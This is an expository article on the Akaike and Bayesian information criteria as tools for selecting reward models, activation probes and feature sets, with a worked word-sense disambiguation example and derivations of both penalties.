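# The Akaike and Bayesian information criteria as guides to choosing reward models and probes for AI systems

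## What has to be chosen, and what AIC and BIC compute

The Akaike information criterion (AIC) and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) are formulas for choosing among statistical models fitted to the same data. Each adds a penalty for a model's complexity to a measure of how poorly it fits the data, and the model with the lowest total is chosen. Complexity is the number of parameters, which are the adjustable numbers set by fitting. Hirotugu Akaike published AIC in the 1970s, and Gideon Schwarz published BIC in 1978. Statisticians use such scores, called information criteria, to decide which variables belong in a regression or how many clusters a data set contains. In the 1990s, language researchers applied both formulas to classifiers that identify which sense of an ambiguous word a sentence uses. *Sequential Model Selection for Word Sense Disambiguation* recommended AIC because BIC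 removed too many of the links between features.

People who build reward models, probes or sets of features for large AI models face the same kind of choice. They have several fitted candidates and a stock of labelled examples, and have to pick the candidate that will do well on unseen data.

### The candidates

A reward model scores the responses of a language model. Developers train it on human or AI preferences and then use its scores to train another model or to filter that model's outputs. The preferences usually come as comparisons, for a reason that *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives: a rater may not know whether a response deserves 7.3 or 8.1, but can often say with confidence which of two responses is better. The Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952, turns scores into predictions about such comparisons. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two responses to the same prompt,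 then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

This is the logistic function of the score difference. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Adding ten points to every score doesn't change any prediction, so comparisons can determine only relative rewards, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

Their survey also describes how developers usually build a reward model. They take a pretrained language model and replace its final output layer with a "head" that outputs a single number. If they fit only the head, as a weighted sum of the language model's existing features, the task is ordinary logistic regression on feature differences, with 4,096 weights for LLaMA 7B. More often they train the whole network. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) did this in *Skywork-Reward*, using models of 8 and 27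 billion parameters and 81,973 preference pairs. They tried several loss functions, and the plain Bradley–Terry loss consistently beat the others.

A probe is a much smaller classifier that takes a network's internal activations as input and predicts some property of the text the network is processing. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Running such a probe adds very little computation because the monitored model already computes the activations. The work informed the probes that Google now runs on user-facing versions of Gemini. The candidates ranged from a linear probe, which computes one weighted sum of the activations at each token and averages the results over the prompt, to designs with several attention heads that weight some tokens far more than others.

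Choosing a set of features means deciding which inputs a classifier or reward model receives. In *SparseRM*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) started with a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. They ranked the features twice, first by how much more often each was active on preferred responses than on rejected ones, and then by the reverse. They kept the top 128 from each ranking and trained a small reward head on the resulting 256 numbers, using about 1,000 labelled examples. An information criterion is one way to choose between keeping 128 features from each ranking and keeping, say, 20 or 1,000.

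### Fit, and why it flatters

Both formulas measure fit by the log-likelihood, which is the sum, over all labelled examples, of the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual label. It is measured in nats, and a perfect score is zero. An example contributes −0.11 nats if the model gave the actual label a probability of 0.9, and −2.30 if it gave it 0.1. Any model that outputs probabilities has a log-likelihood, including Bradley–Terry reward models and most probes. The reward head in *SparseRM* does not have one as it stands, because its training loss only pushes the two scores apart by a margin and assigns no probabilities.

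An invented example shows the problem with choosing a model by fit alone. Suppose raters compared 50 pairs of responses, ten on each of five topics, and the aim is to predict whether they preferred the longer response. They preferred it in 8, 4, 7, 5 and 6 cases out of ten, or 30 out of 50 overall. The simple model has one parameter, a probability of 0.6 for every pair. The detailed model has five, one probability per topic (0.8, 0.4, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.6). On these 50 pairs, the simple model's log-likelihood is −33.65 nats and the detailed model's is −31.50. The detailed model fits better, and it could not have fit worse, because setting all five of its parameters to 0.6 would reproduce the simple model.

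Suppose the raters now judge 50 new pairs and the topics never mattered, so the longer response wins six times out of ten in each. The simple model again scores −33.65, but the detailed model falls to −35.94 because its extra parameters had fit chance patterns in the first sample, such as the run of eight in the first topic. This is overfitting in its original sense, a gain in fit to the training data that comes from noise and makes predictions on new data worse.

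The fresh pairs in the example are held-out data, meaning labelled data kept out of training and used to compare candidates or report their quality. Most builders of probes and reward models choose this way today. *ESSI* (2026), a method for finding the autoencoder features that correspond to a visual concept, sets the number of features without any penalty. It holds out 20% of the images and takes the smallest number of features whose probe reaches 95% of the held-out accuracy of a probe trained on all the features. The split is by image because having patches of the same image on both sides would make the test too easy. Held-out data uses up labels that could have gone into training. AIC and BIC avoid this because both are computed from the training data alone.

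### The two formulas

Write ℓ for the log-likelihood at the best-fitting parameter values, k for the number of parameters and n for the number of observations (for a reward model, the number of preference pairs). Then, in the form that Xu, Ferreira and Tegge (2025), in *What is in the model?*, use,

AIC = −2ℓ + 2k

BIC = −2ℓ + k ln n.

Lower values are better for both AIC and BIC. In the example, the simple model has an AIC of 69.3 and a BIC of 71.2, while the detailed model has an AIC of 73.0 and a BIC of 82.6. The simple model is therefore the better choice by both criteria, and calculating them doesn't require the fresh pairs.

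AIC estimates how well a fitted model will predict new data. A model's fit to its training data overstates this. *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) puts the overstatement at about one nat per parameter for large samples, which is the amount AIC subtracts. BIC instead estimates which candidate model is most probable given the data. It does this by approximating the marginal likelihood, which is the probability a model gives the data when averaged over its prior on parameters rather than computed at the best-fitting values. *Understanding predictive information criteria for Bayesian models* (2013) notes that BIC is not intended to predict performance on new data, and that a complicated model can predict well and have a good AIC but a poor BIC.

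AIC and BIC differ in how much an extra parameter must improve the fit to lower the score. AIC adds 2 for the parameter and subtracts 2 for each nat of log-likelihood gained, so the parameter must raise the log-likelihood by more than 1 nat. BIC adds ln n instead of 2, so the gain must exceed half of ln n, which is 3.8 nats at n = 2,100 and 5.6 nats at n = 80,000, roughly the size of the Skywork data. Equivalently, the parameter must make the training labels more than 2.7 times as probable to lower AIC and more than √n times as probable to lower BIC, a factor of 46 at the smaller sample size and 283 at the larger. BIC is stricter than AIC when n is at least 8.

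In the invented example, four extra parameters raised the log-likelihood by 2.15 nats, less than the 4 required by AIC or the 7.8 required by BIC. A linear reward head is a more realistic case. With 4,096 weights and 80,000 pairs, the penalty is 4,096 nats under AIC and about 23,000 under BIC. Tossing a coin for every pair gives a log-likelihood of about −55,500 nats, so no model could gain more than about 55,500 nats over guessing. The AIC penalty is about 7% of that maximum, and the BIC penalty is about 40%.

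Xu and colleagues ran simulations that show the effect of this difference in strictness. In one, they generated data from a linear model with six candidate variables, three of which had a real effect, and scored all 64 possible subsets. As the sample grew, BIC picked exactly the right three variables almost every time. AIC never did so more than about 69% of the time, and around a tenth of the variables it kept were false. More data does not fix this, because in the standard large-sample theory a worthless parameter clears AIC's fixed threshold of 1 nat by chance roughly one time in six. Xu and colleagues conclude in favour of BIC, which seems right for their purpose of finding the variables behind a mechanism. But they scored the methods on identifying the true variables, not on predicting new data. Including a false variable with a coefficient near zero does little harm to predictions,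 while leaving out a weak but real one can make them worse. AIC's target is therefore more useful to someone who wants a monitor that makes few mistakes, and BIC's to someone who wants to know which features carry a property. Whether either formula hits its target depends on conditions that have to be checked for each set of candidates.

### Three risks under one name

People say "overfitting" of at least three different failures, and the remedies differ.

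One is fitted noise, the failure in the five-topic example. It happens during training, within a single candidate, and AIC's parameter penalty is meant to correct for it. Its severity varies among today's candidates. Reward-model developers have usually stopped after one epoch, a single pass through the training data, because they feared it. But Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained reward models under controlled conditions for *RewardBench 2*, and eight of the eighteen that scored best on the benchmark had trained for two epochs. Kramár and colleagues trained their probes for 1,000 epochs and saw little or no overfitting on validation data.

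Selection luck arises later, when someone compares many candidates and keeps the best. Suppose 100 probes all have a true accuracy of 90%, and someone tests them on 400 held-out examples. By chance, each measured accuracy will typically differ from 90% by about 1.5 percentage points, and if the probes' errors are independent, the winner will score close to 94%. That score is too high because it is the highest of a hundred, not because any probe fitted noise in training. Probes trained on the same data share many of their errors, which reduces the effect but does not remove it. AIC and BIC do not correct for selection luck, because they penalize the number of parameters in each candidate and not the number of candidates, so a hundred probes of equal size all receive the same penalty.

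The standard remedy is to report results on a further set of data that played no part in the choice. Kramár and colleagues trained each probe design from 100 random starting points, kept the one with the lowest loss on a validation set and reported its loss on a separate test set. Compared with the median starting point, this lowered the test loss by 0.008 on average, and by only 0.003 for the typical design. Changing the design mattered much more. The best design had a test loss of 0.025, and the averaging linear probe had a test loss of 0.064. The starting point with the lowest test loss was often much better than the one they had picked, partly through luck and partly because they had deliberately drawn the validation and test sets from different sources. When the final data do influence the choice, the reported figures are a less reliable guide to performance on new data. *The Entanglement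 Wall* (2026), a study of probes that flag harmful requests, acknowledges that the candidates in one supplementary analysis were included because of a ranking already observed on the target data, so their results may be optimistic for new cases.

Over-optimisation happens after the choice has been made and mainly concerns reward models. The policy is the language model whose outputs developers train or select to score well under the reward model. Over-optimisation means pushing the policy towards high scores until true quality falls. A reward model may be accurate on average over the pairs in its data set and still overrate some unusual kinds of response. Training then steers the policy towards those responses. Liu, Shi and Sun describe the typical result as repetitive, overly verbose or stylistically exaggerated text that scores well but that people judge poorly. They conclude that held-out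 accuracy on preference pairs cannot guarantee good results downstream. This limit applies even more strongly to AIC and BIC, because both formulas use only the original pairs, and the responses that matter may be ones no model had produced when raters judged those pairs.

In *RewardBench 2*, how well benchmark accuracy predicted a reward model's performance depended on how the model was used. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each pick the best of 16 ready-made responses, and performance on this task had a correlation of 0.87 with accuracy on their benchmark. They also trained policies against 17 reward models. When the reward model had a different base model from the policy, even top scorers on the benchmark often failed to improve the policy. The problem was more a mismatch between the two models than over-optimization, but a builder who had chosen by benchmark accuracy would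 still have chosen badly.

One guard against over-optimisation is to evaluate the policy with a reward model that was not used to train it. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of training conversational models in production, describes two reward models, one that scores single responses and one that compares pairs. Only the first model's scores guide training, but both models are used in evaluation. This protection is partial because both models started from the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model and were trained on the same preference data, so they may well overrate the same responses.

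## Running the selection on a small language classifier

Word-sense disambiguation is the task of determining which sense of an ambiguous word is meant. The noun "bill", for example, can mean a proposed law or a request for payment, and a program that translates English into Spanish has to determine which, because Spanish has a separate term for each. One way to determine the sense is to have people label a thousand or so sentences with the intended sense, then fit a classifier that predicts it from features of the sentence. In 1997, Ted Pedersen, Rebecca Bruce and Janyce Wiebe used AIC and BIC to choose the form of such classifiers in *Sequential Model Selection for Word Sense Disambiguation*. Their problem resembles choosing a probe, since both involve a label to predict, a limited number of labelled examples and many candidate models. It is also small enough for a reader to check the selection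 by hand.

### Why a full table fails

Each sentence had at most eight features. One recorded the form of the ambiguous word, which was singular or plural for a noun and the tense for a verb (adjectives had no such feature). Four recorded the parts of speech of the two words before it and the two words after it, each with 25 possible tags. The last three recorded whether certain marker words appeared anywhere in the sentence. *Learning Probabilistic Models of Word Sense Disambiguation* (Pedersen, 1998) lists the marker words for "interest" as "in", "percent" and "rate". The label for "interest" was one of six dictionary senses, including money paid for a loan, a share in a company and readiness to give attention.

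The most direct classifier is a table of counts with one cell for every combination of feature values and sense. To classify a sentence, we find the six cells that match its features, one for each sense, and pick the sense with the highest count. For "interest" the table has 2 × 25⁴ × 2³ × 6 = 37,500,000 cells, and there were about 2,100 training sentences, so more than 99.99% of the cells are empty. Because maximum likelihood gives an empty cell a probability of zero, the table cannot classify most new sentences.

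Naive Bayes, a much older classifier, avoids the problem by assuming that the features are independent of each other once the sense is known. It needs only a small table for each feature against the sense. Pedersen counts 534 cells in total for "interest", of which 37% were still empty. The assumption is false for language, because a noun or an adjective is much more likely than a verb after an article, whatever sense "interest" has. A selection method is used to decide which of these dependencies justify the parameters they add.

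### Models built from cliques

Bruce and Wiebe had applied decomposable models to this problem, a family that covers both extremes and everything between them. Each model is a graph whose nodes are the variables, including the label, and whose links join variables that depend on each other directly. Two variables without a link are independent given the variables on the paths that connect them. A clique is a group of nodes that are all linked to one another and that no other node can join. Each clique has its own table of counts, whose entries are the model's parameters.

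Pedersen illustrates this with "bill" and four yes-or-no features: whether the sentence contains "Congress" (C), "veto" (V), "restaurant" (R) or "tip" (T). With the sense S, a full table has 32 cells. Suppose instead that the graph has two cliques, CSV and RST. Then

P(c, v, r, t, s) = P(c, s, v) × P(r, s, t) / P(s).

Both clique tables include the sense, so the division keeps it from being counted twice. Two tables of eight cells replace one table of 32. Each cell is also estimated from more sentences, because a sentence has to match on only three variables to count towards it, instead of five. To classify a new sentence, one computes the product for each sense and chooses the sense with the largest product.

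A graph qualifies as decomposable only if every loop of four or more links has a shortcut, meaning a link between two nodes that are not neighbours on the loop. Bruce and Wiebe explain in *Decomposable Modeling in Natural Language Processing* (1999) that the joint probability of such a model always breaks down into clique tables divided by the tables of their overlaps, so fitting the model requires only counting. Other graphs need repeated numerical fitting, which slows a search that has to fit hundreds of candidates.

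Naive Bayes is the decomposable model with a link from the label to each feature and no other links. A graph with no links treats all the variables as independent, so it always predicts the most frequent sense. The full table is the graph with every possible link. A feature with no direct link to the label contributes the same factor to every sense and so doesn't affect the prediction, which means that choosing a graph also selects the features.

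### One link at a time

A noun with eight features gives nine variables and 36 possible links, and so about 69 billion graphs, only some of which are decomposable. Pedersen and his colleagues used a greedy search that changed one link at a time and never reversed a change, so they did not have to try every graph.

The search needs a measure of misfit. Pedersen's dissertation uses the log-likelihood ratio,

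G² = 2 Σ fᵢ ln(fᵢ / eᵢ),

where fᵢ is the number of training examples with the i-th combination of values and eᵢ is the number the model leads one to expect. Combinations that never occur contribute nothing. The result is twice the difference in log-likelihood between the full table and the model, so the full table scores zero and every simpler model scores zero or more. (The formula printed in 1997 has the fraction upside down and lacks the factor of 2. Taken literally, it would make misfit a negative number.)

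Write ΔG² for the change in misfit when a link goes in or comes out, and Δdof for the change in degrees of freedom, which here means the number of parameters. With N training examples, the scores are

AIC score = ΔG² − 2 × Δdof

BIC score = ΔG² − ln N × Δdof.

These are the previous section's formulas applied to the difference between two models. The score is the amount by which AIC or BIC falls when the search adds a link, or rises when it removes one, so a positive score favours an addition and a negative score favours a removal. Pedersen excludes from Δdof any parameter that cannot be estimated because the relevant combination never occurs in the data.

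A forward search then runs as follows:

1. Start with no links.
2. List every decomposable graph that has one more link than the current one.
3. Score each of them, and move to the one with the highest score if that score is positive.
4. Repeat from step 2, and stop when no score is positive or no links remain to be added.

A backward search starts from the full graph, removes the link with the lowest score at each step, and stops when no score is negative. There is good reason to prefer a forward search when data are sparse, because its early comparisons involve small, well-filled tables, while a backward search begins with models whose tables are almost entirely empty.

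### The procedure on 24 observations

Pedersen works through both searches on an example with three yes-or-no variables and 24 observations. Each cell below gives the number of observations with one combination of values.

| | C = 0 | C = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A = 0, B = 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A = 0, B = 1 | 5 | 12 |
| A = 1, B = 0 | 0 | 3 |
| A = 1, B = 1 | 2 | 1 |

A is 0 in 18 of the 24 cases, B is 1 in 20 and C is 1 in 17. If the three were independent, the combination A = 0, B = 1, C = 1 would be expected to occur 24 × (18/24) × (20/24) × (17/24) = 10.6 times, but it occurs 12 times. Summing the contributions of all eight combinations gives a G² of 10.14 for the model with no links, which the forward search is meant to reduce.

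Pedersen scores the candidates by AIC and counts one parameter for each link. The last column below shows BIC computed from the same values of ΔG². BIC's penalty per parameter is ln 24, or 3.18, compared with 2 for AIC.

| Step | Link to add | ΔG² | AIC score | BIC score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | AB | 5.58 | 3.58 | 2.40 |
| 1 | BC | 3.07 | 1.07 | −0.11 |
| 1 | AC | 0.06 | −1.94 | −3.12 |
| 2 | BC | 3.08 | 1.08 | −0.10 |
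| 2 | AC | 0.06 | −1.94 | −3.12 |
| 3 | AC | 1.48 | −0.52 | search already over |

Both criteria add the link AB first. AIC then adds BC, because the gain of 3.08 exceeds the penalty of 2. It stops there because the gain from the only remaining link is smaller than its penalty. The final AIC model has the cliques AB and BC. Under BIC, the gain from BC falls 0.10 short of the penalty, so selection stops with the single link AB.

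In the last row, the gain from adding AC is 1.48, up from 0.06 at the start, because AC now completes the triangle and turns the model into the full table, which also allows the three variables to interact jointly. An ordinary count would add two parameters for this step, so AC would be rejected by a wider margin.

The backward search starts from the full table, with a G² of zero. Removing AC raises G² by 1.48, removing BC raises it by 4.49 and removing AB raises it by 7.00. AIC subtracts 2 from each increase, which leaves only AC with a negative score, so the search removes AC. (In the dissertation's text, the model without AB wins this step, but in its table that model has the worst score of the three.) From there, removing BC would raise G² by 3.08 and removing AB would raise it by 5.59. Both exceed 2, so the AIC search stops at the model that the forward search found. BIC subtracts 3.18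 instead of 2, so its search also removes BC, then stops at the same model as its forward search.

Now suppose that C is the label and A and B are the features. BIC's graph has no link to C, so its classifier uses no features and gives C = 1 a probability of 17/24, or 0.71, in every case. AIC's classifier uses B. It gives C = 1 a probability of 0.65 when B is 1, and of exactly 1 when B is 0, because C was 1 in all four of those cases. Both classifiers predict C = 1 every time, so their accuracy is identical. The extra link in AIC's graph changes only the probabilities, and the probability of 1 is based on four observations. A new case with B = 0 and C = 0 would have a log-likelihood of minus infinity under AIC's classifier.

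The link that ranked highest under both criteria, AB, joins two features and has no effect on the prediction of C in either final model.

### Twelve words from the Wall Street Journal

The main experiment used four nouns ("interest", "bill", "concern" and "drug"), four verbs ("close", "help", "agree" and "include") and four adjectives ("chief", "public", "last" and "common"). For each word, Pedersen, Bruce and Wiebe had between 800 and 3,000 hand-labelled newspaper sentences, which they split randomly 10 to 1 into training and test sets. They ran both searches with four criteria, which gave eight models per word. The criteria were AIC, BIC and two significance tests, which keep a link if it improves the fit by more than chance would plausibly explain. One test used the standard chi-squared approximation and the other used simulated samples. Both tests require a cutoff, and the researchers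 tried four and reported the one that produced the most accurate models.

| Classifier | Search | Average accuracy | Average number of links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | none | .8477 | 8 |
| AIC | backward | .8406 | 14 |
| AIC | forward | .8393 | 11 |
| BIC | forward | .8229 | 6 |
| Chi-squared test | forward | .8217 | 11 |
| BIC | backward | .8108 | 6 |
| Chi-squared test | backward | .8039 | 10 |
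| Simulated test | backward | .7778 | 12 |
| Most frequent sense | none | .7373 | 0 |
| Simulated test | forward | .7119 | 19 |

Some of these gaps are too small to mean anything. The reported accuracies imply test sets of between 89 sentences (for "public") and 326 (for "last"), so the standard error for a single word runs from about 1.5 percentage points to 5. For an average over twelve words it is about 0.9 points. Since all the classifiers faced the same test sentences, the fairer calculation takes the difference between two classifiers on each word and looks at how much it varies across words:

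- Naive Bayes leads backward AIC by 0.7 points, with a standard error of 0.7.
- AIC leads BIC by 3.0 points in the backward search, with a standard error of 1.5.
- AIC leads BIC by 1.6 points in the forward search, with a standard error of 0.8.

AIC's ten-point lead over always choosing the most frequent sense is clearly real. Its lead over BIC is about two standard errors in either search direction, so it is probably real but not certain. There is no sign that searching for a model improved on Naive Bayes, which uses no search.

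A year later Pedersen repeated the comparison with tenfold cross-validation, which gives steadier figures because each tenth of the data serves once as the test set. Forward and backward searches averaged .836 and .829 with AIC and .828 and .813 with BIC, while Naive Bayes averaged .838. AIC's lead over BIC was about half what it had been in the earlier comparison. Naive Bayes did not differ significantly from either AIC search on any word.

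AIC's remaining advantage came mostly from a few words. In the backward search, BIC trailed AIC by 7.5 points on "interest", 7.1 on "concern" and 6.4 on "close". But BIC led by 3.7 points on "include", and in the forward search it led by 3.4 on "concern". The 1997 recommendation of AIC was reasonable for this kind of data, but it doesn't follow that BIC is worse for classifiers in general, or even for every word here.

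### What BIC threw away

In the 1997 experiment, the backward search with BIC removed all four part-of-speech features for the word "interest", leaving the singular-or-plural feature and the three marker words. The resulting classifier was right 63.1% of the time. With AIC, the search removed only one part-of-speech feature, and the classifier was right 74.2% of the time. The record of the BIC search shows that it had reached much more accurate models earlier but continued to remove features.

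The cause is the number of parameters that a feature with many values adds. A direct link between six senses and 25 part-of-speech tags adds 5 × 24 = 120 parameters, while a link between six senses and a marker word, which is either present or absent, adds five. With 2,100 training sentences, AIC requires the first link to raise the log-likelihood by 120 nats and BIC requires 459, or about 0.06 and 0.22 nats per sentence. The uncertainty about the sense of "interest", calculated from how often each sense occurs, is about 1.3 nats per sentence. BIC would therefore reject a neighbouring word's part of speech unless it removed roughly a sixth of that uncertainty, while AIC would require less than a twentieth. Leaving out combinations that never occur lowers both penalties by the same proportion.

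Many of those 120 parameters describe rare tags alongside rare senses and contribute little, but the criterion penalizes each one in full. A person choosing features by hand might have merged the 25 tags into five or six broader classes, which would have cut the penalty for each link by about four-fifths, perhaps enough to keep the links under BIC. The selection of a feature thus depended partly on how finely someone had coded it. Whether 2 and ln N are the right penalties per parameter for tables this sparse is a separate question about the theory behind the two criteria.

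### Scoring the joint distribution

The other difficulty affects AIC and BIC equally. A classifier needs only the probability of the label given the features, but the searches scored each model on how well it described the features and the label together, which is a much larger task.

In *Bayesian Network Classifiers*, Friedman, Geiger and Goldszmidt (1997) described the problem for Bayesian networks, a closely related family of models that also represent dependencies as a graph, but with arrows in place of plain links. They searched for the network with the best description-length score, which is the negative log-likelihood plus half of ln N per parameter, or half of BIC. The networks they found were significantly better classifiers than Naive Bayes on some benchmark data sets and worse on others, even though the search could have chosen Naive Bayes.

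Their explanation starts by splitting the log-likelihood of the training data into two sums:

ℓ = Σ ln P(label | features) + Σ ln P(features).

Only the first sum matters for classification. It stays about the same size as features are added, while the second grows because any particular combination of many features is improbable. With enough features, the second sum dominates, and a network can score well by modeling how the features relate to each other even if it predicts the label badly.

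For "interest", the label accounts for at most 1.3 nats per sentence, while the eight features can take 6.25 million combinations of values, which would amount to 15.6 nats if all were equally likely. Real sentences are far more regular than that, but the features clearly still contain much more information than the label. Of the 21 links in AIC's backward model for "interest", 14 join one feature to another. These links may still help the classifier, since two features can indicate a sense in combination that neither indicates alone. But the search favored links for any improvement in the joint description, whether or not it helped with the sense. In the small example, the link AB improved the joint description without helping the classifier.

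This may be part of the reason the searches failed to beat Naive Bayes, but a simpler possible explanation is that Naive Bayes has few parameters, which makes it stable across samples. Pedersen trained Naive Bayes and a decision tree on a thousand random samples of 400 sentences and divided their errors into bias, the part that persists across samples, and variance, the part that changes with the sample. For "interest", Naive Bayes had a bias of .212 and a variance of .051, while the tree had .189 and .089. Naive Bayes loses some accuracy because its independence assumption is false, but its stability makes up for the loss. A search would have faced this trade-off even with a perfectly chosen score. This evidence is indirect, however, because the decision tree was not one of the models chosen by AIC or BIC.

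Researchers have tried to repair this by restricting the candidate graphs or by changing the score. Friedman and colleagues took the first approach. They kept every link from the label to a feature, as in Naive Bayes, and allowed additional links among the features only in the shape of a tree. This guarantees that every feature counts towards the prediction, and the resulting classifiers were significantly better than Naive Bayes across their benchmarks. *Learning Bayesian Network Classifiers by Maximizing Conditional Likelihood* takes the second approach. It describes a search that scores each graph by the first sum alone but still sets the parameters by ordinary counting, which keeps the computation manageable. On a large set of benchmarks, the resulting networks estimated label probabilities better than Naive Bayes, the tree-shaped models or networks chosen in the usual way.

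Bruce and Wiebe avoided the mismatch in a third way. They used a forward search to generate a sequence of models, then chose among candidates that included Naive Bayes by accuracy on a held-out part of the training data. Their earlier work had also made the final choice by predictive accuracy. In the 1999 experiment on 34 words, the chosen models averaged 76.4%, against 75.0% for Naive Bayes, and were significantly better on six words and significantly worse on none. Always choosing the best model in each sequence would have raised the average to 80.8%. That figure is inflated because it relies on the test data to identify the best models, but it suggests that the searches were producing better classifiers than the available selection methods could reliably identify.

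A modern probe usually avoids this problem. Logistic regression models the label given the activations, not the activations themselves, so its log-likelihood contains only the first sum. The same holds for a Bradley–Terry reward model, which predicts the rater's choice and not the text of the responses, although reward models have a similar mismatch between predicting choices and guiding a policy. Some simple probes fit a distribution to the activations of each class, and these have the same problem as in 1997. An AIC computed from that joint likelihood would mostly measure how well the probe describes activations.

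### Averaging instead of choosing

For "bill", forward AIC chose a model with 20 links and forward BIC chose one with 11, yet both were right 85.1% of the time under cross-validation. Pedersen instead concluded from such results that the data may not identify a single best model, and that committing to the one that scores slightly higher discards the information in the others.

His alternative, the Naive Mix, keeps every model that the forward AIC search passes through, from the graph with no links to the final model. It averages the probabilities these models give to each combination of features and sense, weighting the models equally, and predicts the sense with the highest average. In the cross-validated comparison, its accuracy was .854, against .836 for the final model alone. It was significantly more accurate than Naive Bayes on three of the twelve words and significantly less accurate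 on none. C4.5, a decision-tree program, did about as well as the Naive Mix, at .852.

Some of the improvement from averaging may come from filling in zeros, rather than from accounting for uncertainty about the best model. A single complex model can't choose a sense when a sentence falls in empty cells, and Pedersen's measure of accuracy counts a missing answer as an error. The simplest graph in the average gives every sense some probability, so the average can always choose one. Adding a small constant to every count would also have removed the zeros.

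Better features made a larger difference than any of these refinements. On "interest" the Naive Mix reached 80.0%, up from 75.7% for the forward AIC model. Hwee Tou Ng and Hian Beng Lee had already reported 87% for the same six senses with a method that compares each new sentence to stored examples. Pedersen suggests that their method may have done better because it also used the actual words next to "interest", while his own features recorded only those words' parts of speech. AIC and BIC could not have identified that improvement, because they only rank the candidates they are given.

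## Checking whether the penalty is valid for the candidates

AIC's penalty is one nat per parameter, and BIC's is half of ln n per parameter. Both penalties come from approximating the log-likelihood near its maximum as a parabola. When the approximation is good, the number of parameters is the only fact about a model needed to correct its fit. When it is poor, as it probably was for the sparse word-sense tables, the formulas still give scores, but AIC no longer estimates how well a model will predict, and BIC no longer estimates how probable the model is.

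### Where one nat per parameter comes from

AIC estimates the log-likelihood that a fitted model would have on a fresh sample as large as the training sample. The training fit overstates this because the same data serve both to fit the model and to check it, as Efron (1986) explained in *How Biased Is the Apparent Error Rate of a Prediction Rule?*

To find the size of the overstatement, let θ̂ be the fitted parameter values and θ* the values with the highest average log-likelihood over unlimited data. θ* does not depend on either sample, so on average it has the same log-likelihood on both. The overstatement therefore comes entirely from the distance between θ̂ and θ*.

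On the training sample, θ̂ scores higher than θ*, because fitting picked the values that score highest there. The slope of the log-likelihood is zero at θ̂, so the leading term of a Taylor expansion is the quadratic one:

ℓ(θ̂) − ℓ(θ*) ≈ (n/2) (θ̂ − θ*)ᵀ J (θ̂ − θ*).

Here J is a k-by-k matrix that measures how sharply the log-likelihood per observation curves downward in each direction. On the fresh sample, θ* fits better than θ̂ because it maximizes the log-likelihood for unlimited data. Expanding around θ* shows that the log-likelihood of θ̂ on that sample is lower by the same quadratic expression. Chen, Bu and Wornell (2023) give both expansions in *Gibbs-Based Information Criteria and the Over-Parameterized Regime*.

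With one parameter, the expression is half the squared distance between θ̂ and θ*, measured in standard errors. That squared distance averages 1, so the expression averages half a nat, or k/2 nats with k parameters. On average, the log-likelihood of θ̂ is k/2 nats higher than that of θ* on the training sample and k/2 nats lower on a fresh sample, so the training log-likelihood overstates the fresh one by k. AIC subtracts k from the training log-likelihood and, by convention, multiplies the result by −2.

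The invented example of 50 preference pairs on five topics closely matches this. The detailed model had four unnecessary parameters, so on average it should gain 2 nats on the training pairs and lose 2 on the fresh ones. It gained 2.15 and lost 2.29.

### When the model is wrong

One step of the argument assumed that the model is true, in the sense that some setting of its parameters gives the real probabilities. Only then does the curvature J correctly predict how far θ̂ scatters around θ*. In 1976 Kei Takeuchi worked out the general case, which needs a second matrix, I, for how much the slope of the log-likelihood varies from one observation to the next. The overstatement is then

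trace(I J⁻¹),

where the trace is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. If the model is true, I equals J, their quotient is the identity matrix, and the trace is k. Takeuchi's information criterion (TIC) puts an estimate of this trace where AIC has k.

Suppose a model fixes the variance of measurements around an unknown mean at 1, but the real variance is 3. The expected squared error of the fitted mean is then three times what the model implies, and the correct penalty for this single parameter is 3 nats instead of 1. In logistic regression, the mismatch comes from wrong probabilities. If a probe gives a group of examples a probability of 10% and the true rate is 30%, those examples contribute 2.8 times as much to I as to J. If the probe gives 30% and the true rate is 10%, the ratio is 0.6. The correct penalty can therefore be larger or smaller than k.

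People rarely use TIC in place of AIC, for good reason. *Combining predictions from linear models when training and test inputs differ* (2014) points out that estimates of TIC's trace have a large variance, whereas AIC's k is biased but has no variance. The bias also matters less because a badly wrong model loses log-likelihood in proportion to n, which soon outweighs any error in a fixed penalty.

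For a probe with 4,096 weights, each matrix has about 17 million entries, which an ordinary computer can handle. The matrices for a whole network are far too large, so *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift* (2026), a benchmark of measures meant to predict how networks perform on new data, uses only their diagonals. This ignores all the interactions between parameters, which are numerous in networks.

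### Where half of ln n comes from

BIC approximates the marginal likelihood, which, for a prior π on the parameters, is

m = ∫ exp(ℓ(θ)) π(θ) dθ.

With enough data, almost all of this integral comes from a small region around θ̂. Laplace's approximation replaces the log-likelihood in that region by its parabola and the prior by its value at θ̂. What remains is the integral of a bell curve, which has a known formula, and taking logarithms gives

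ln m ≈ ℓ(θ̂) − (k/2) ln n + (k/2) ln 2π − ½ ln |J| + ln π(θ̂),

where |J| is the determinant of J. The ln n is there because the bell curve narrows as data accumulate. Its width in each direction is proportional to 1/√n, so four times as much data halves the range of values that fit well. The average over the prior then falls by a factor of two per parameter relative to the peak, and ln 2 is half of ln 4.

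BIC keeps the first two terms and multiplies them by −2. It drops the other three because they do not grow with n, but they do grow with k, so they can be large for a reward head. If a head has 4,096 weights whose fitted values are all very close to zero, narrowing the prior's standard deviation from 1 to 0.1 makes the prior ten times as dense at each fitted value. This raises the log marginal likelihood by 2.3 nats per weight, or 9,400 nats in total. BIC doesn't change, even though 9,400 nats is about 40% of its entire penalty at 80,000 pairs, which is about 23,000 nats. A statistician can usually ignore the prior when comparing regressions with three and four variables, but not when trying to find the more probable of two reward heads with thousands of weights.

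### The conditions, candidate by candidate

The derivations of AIC and BIC both require independent observations, many more observations than parameters, and parameters fitted by maximum likelihood. Different parameter values must give different predictions, and the log-likelihood must have a unique optimum that lies inside the permitted range, not at its edge. The log-likelihood must also be smooth at that optimum and curve downward in every direction. AIC also requires the new data to come from the same source as the old.

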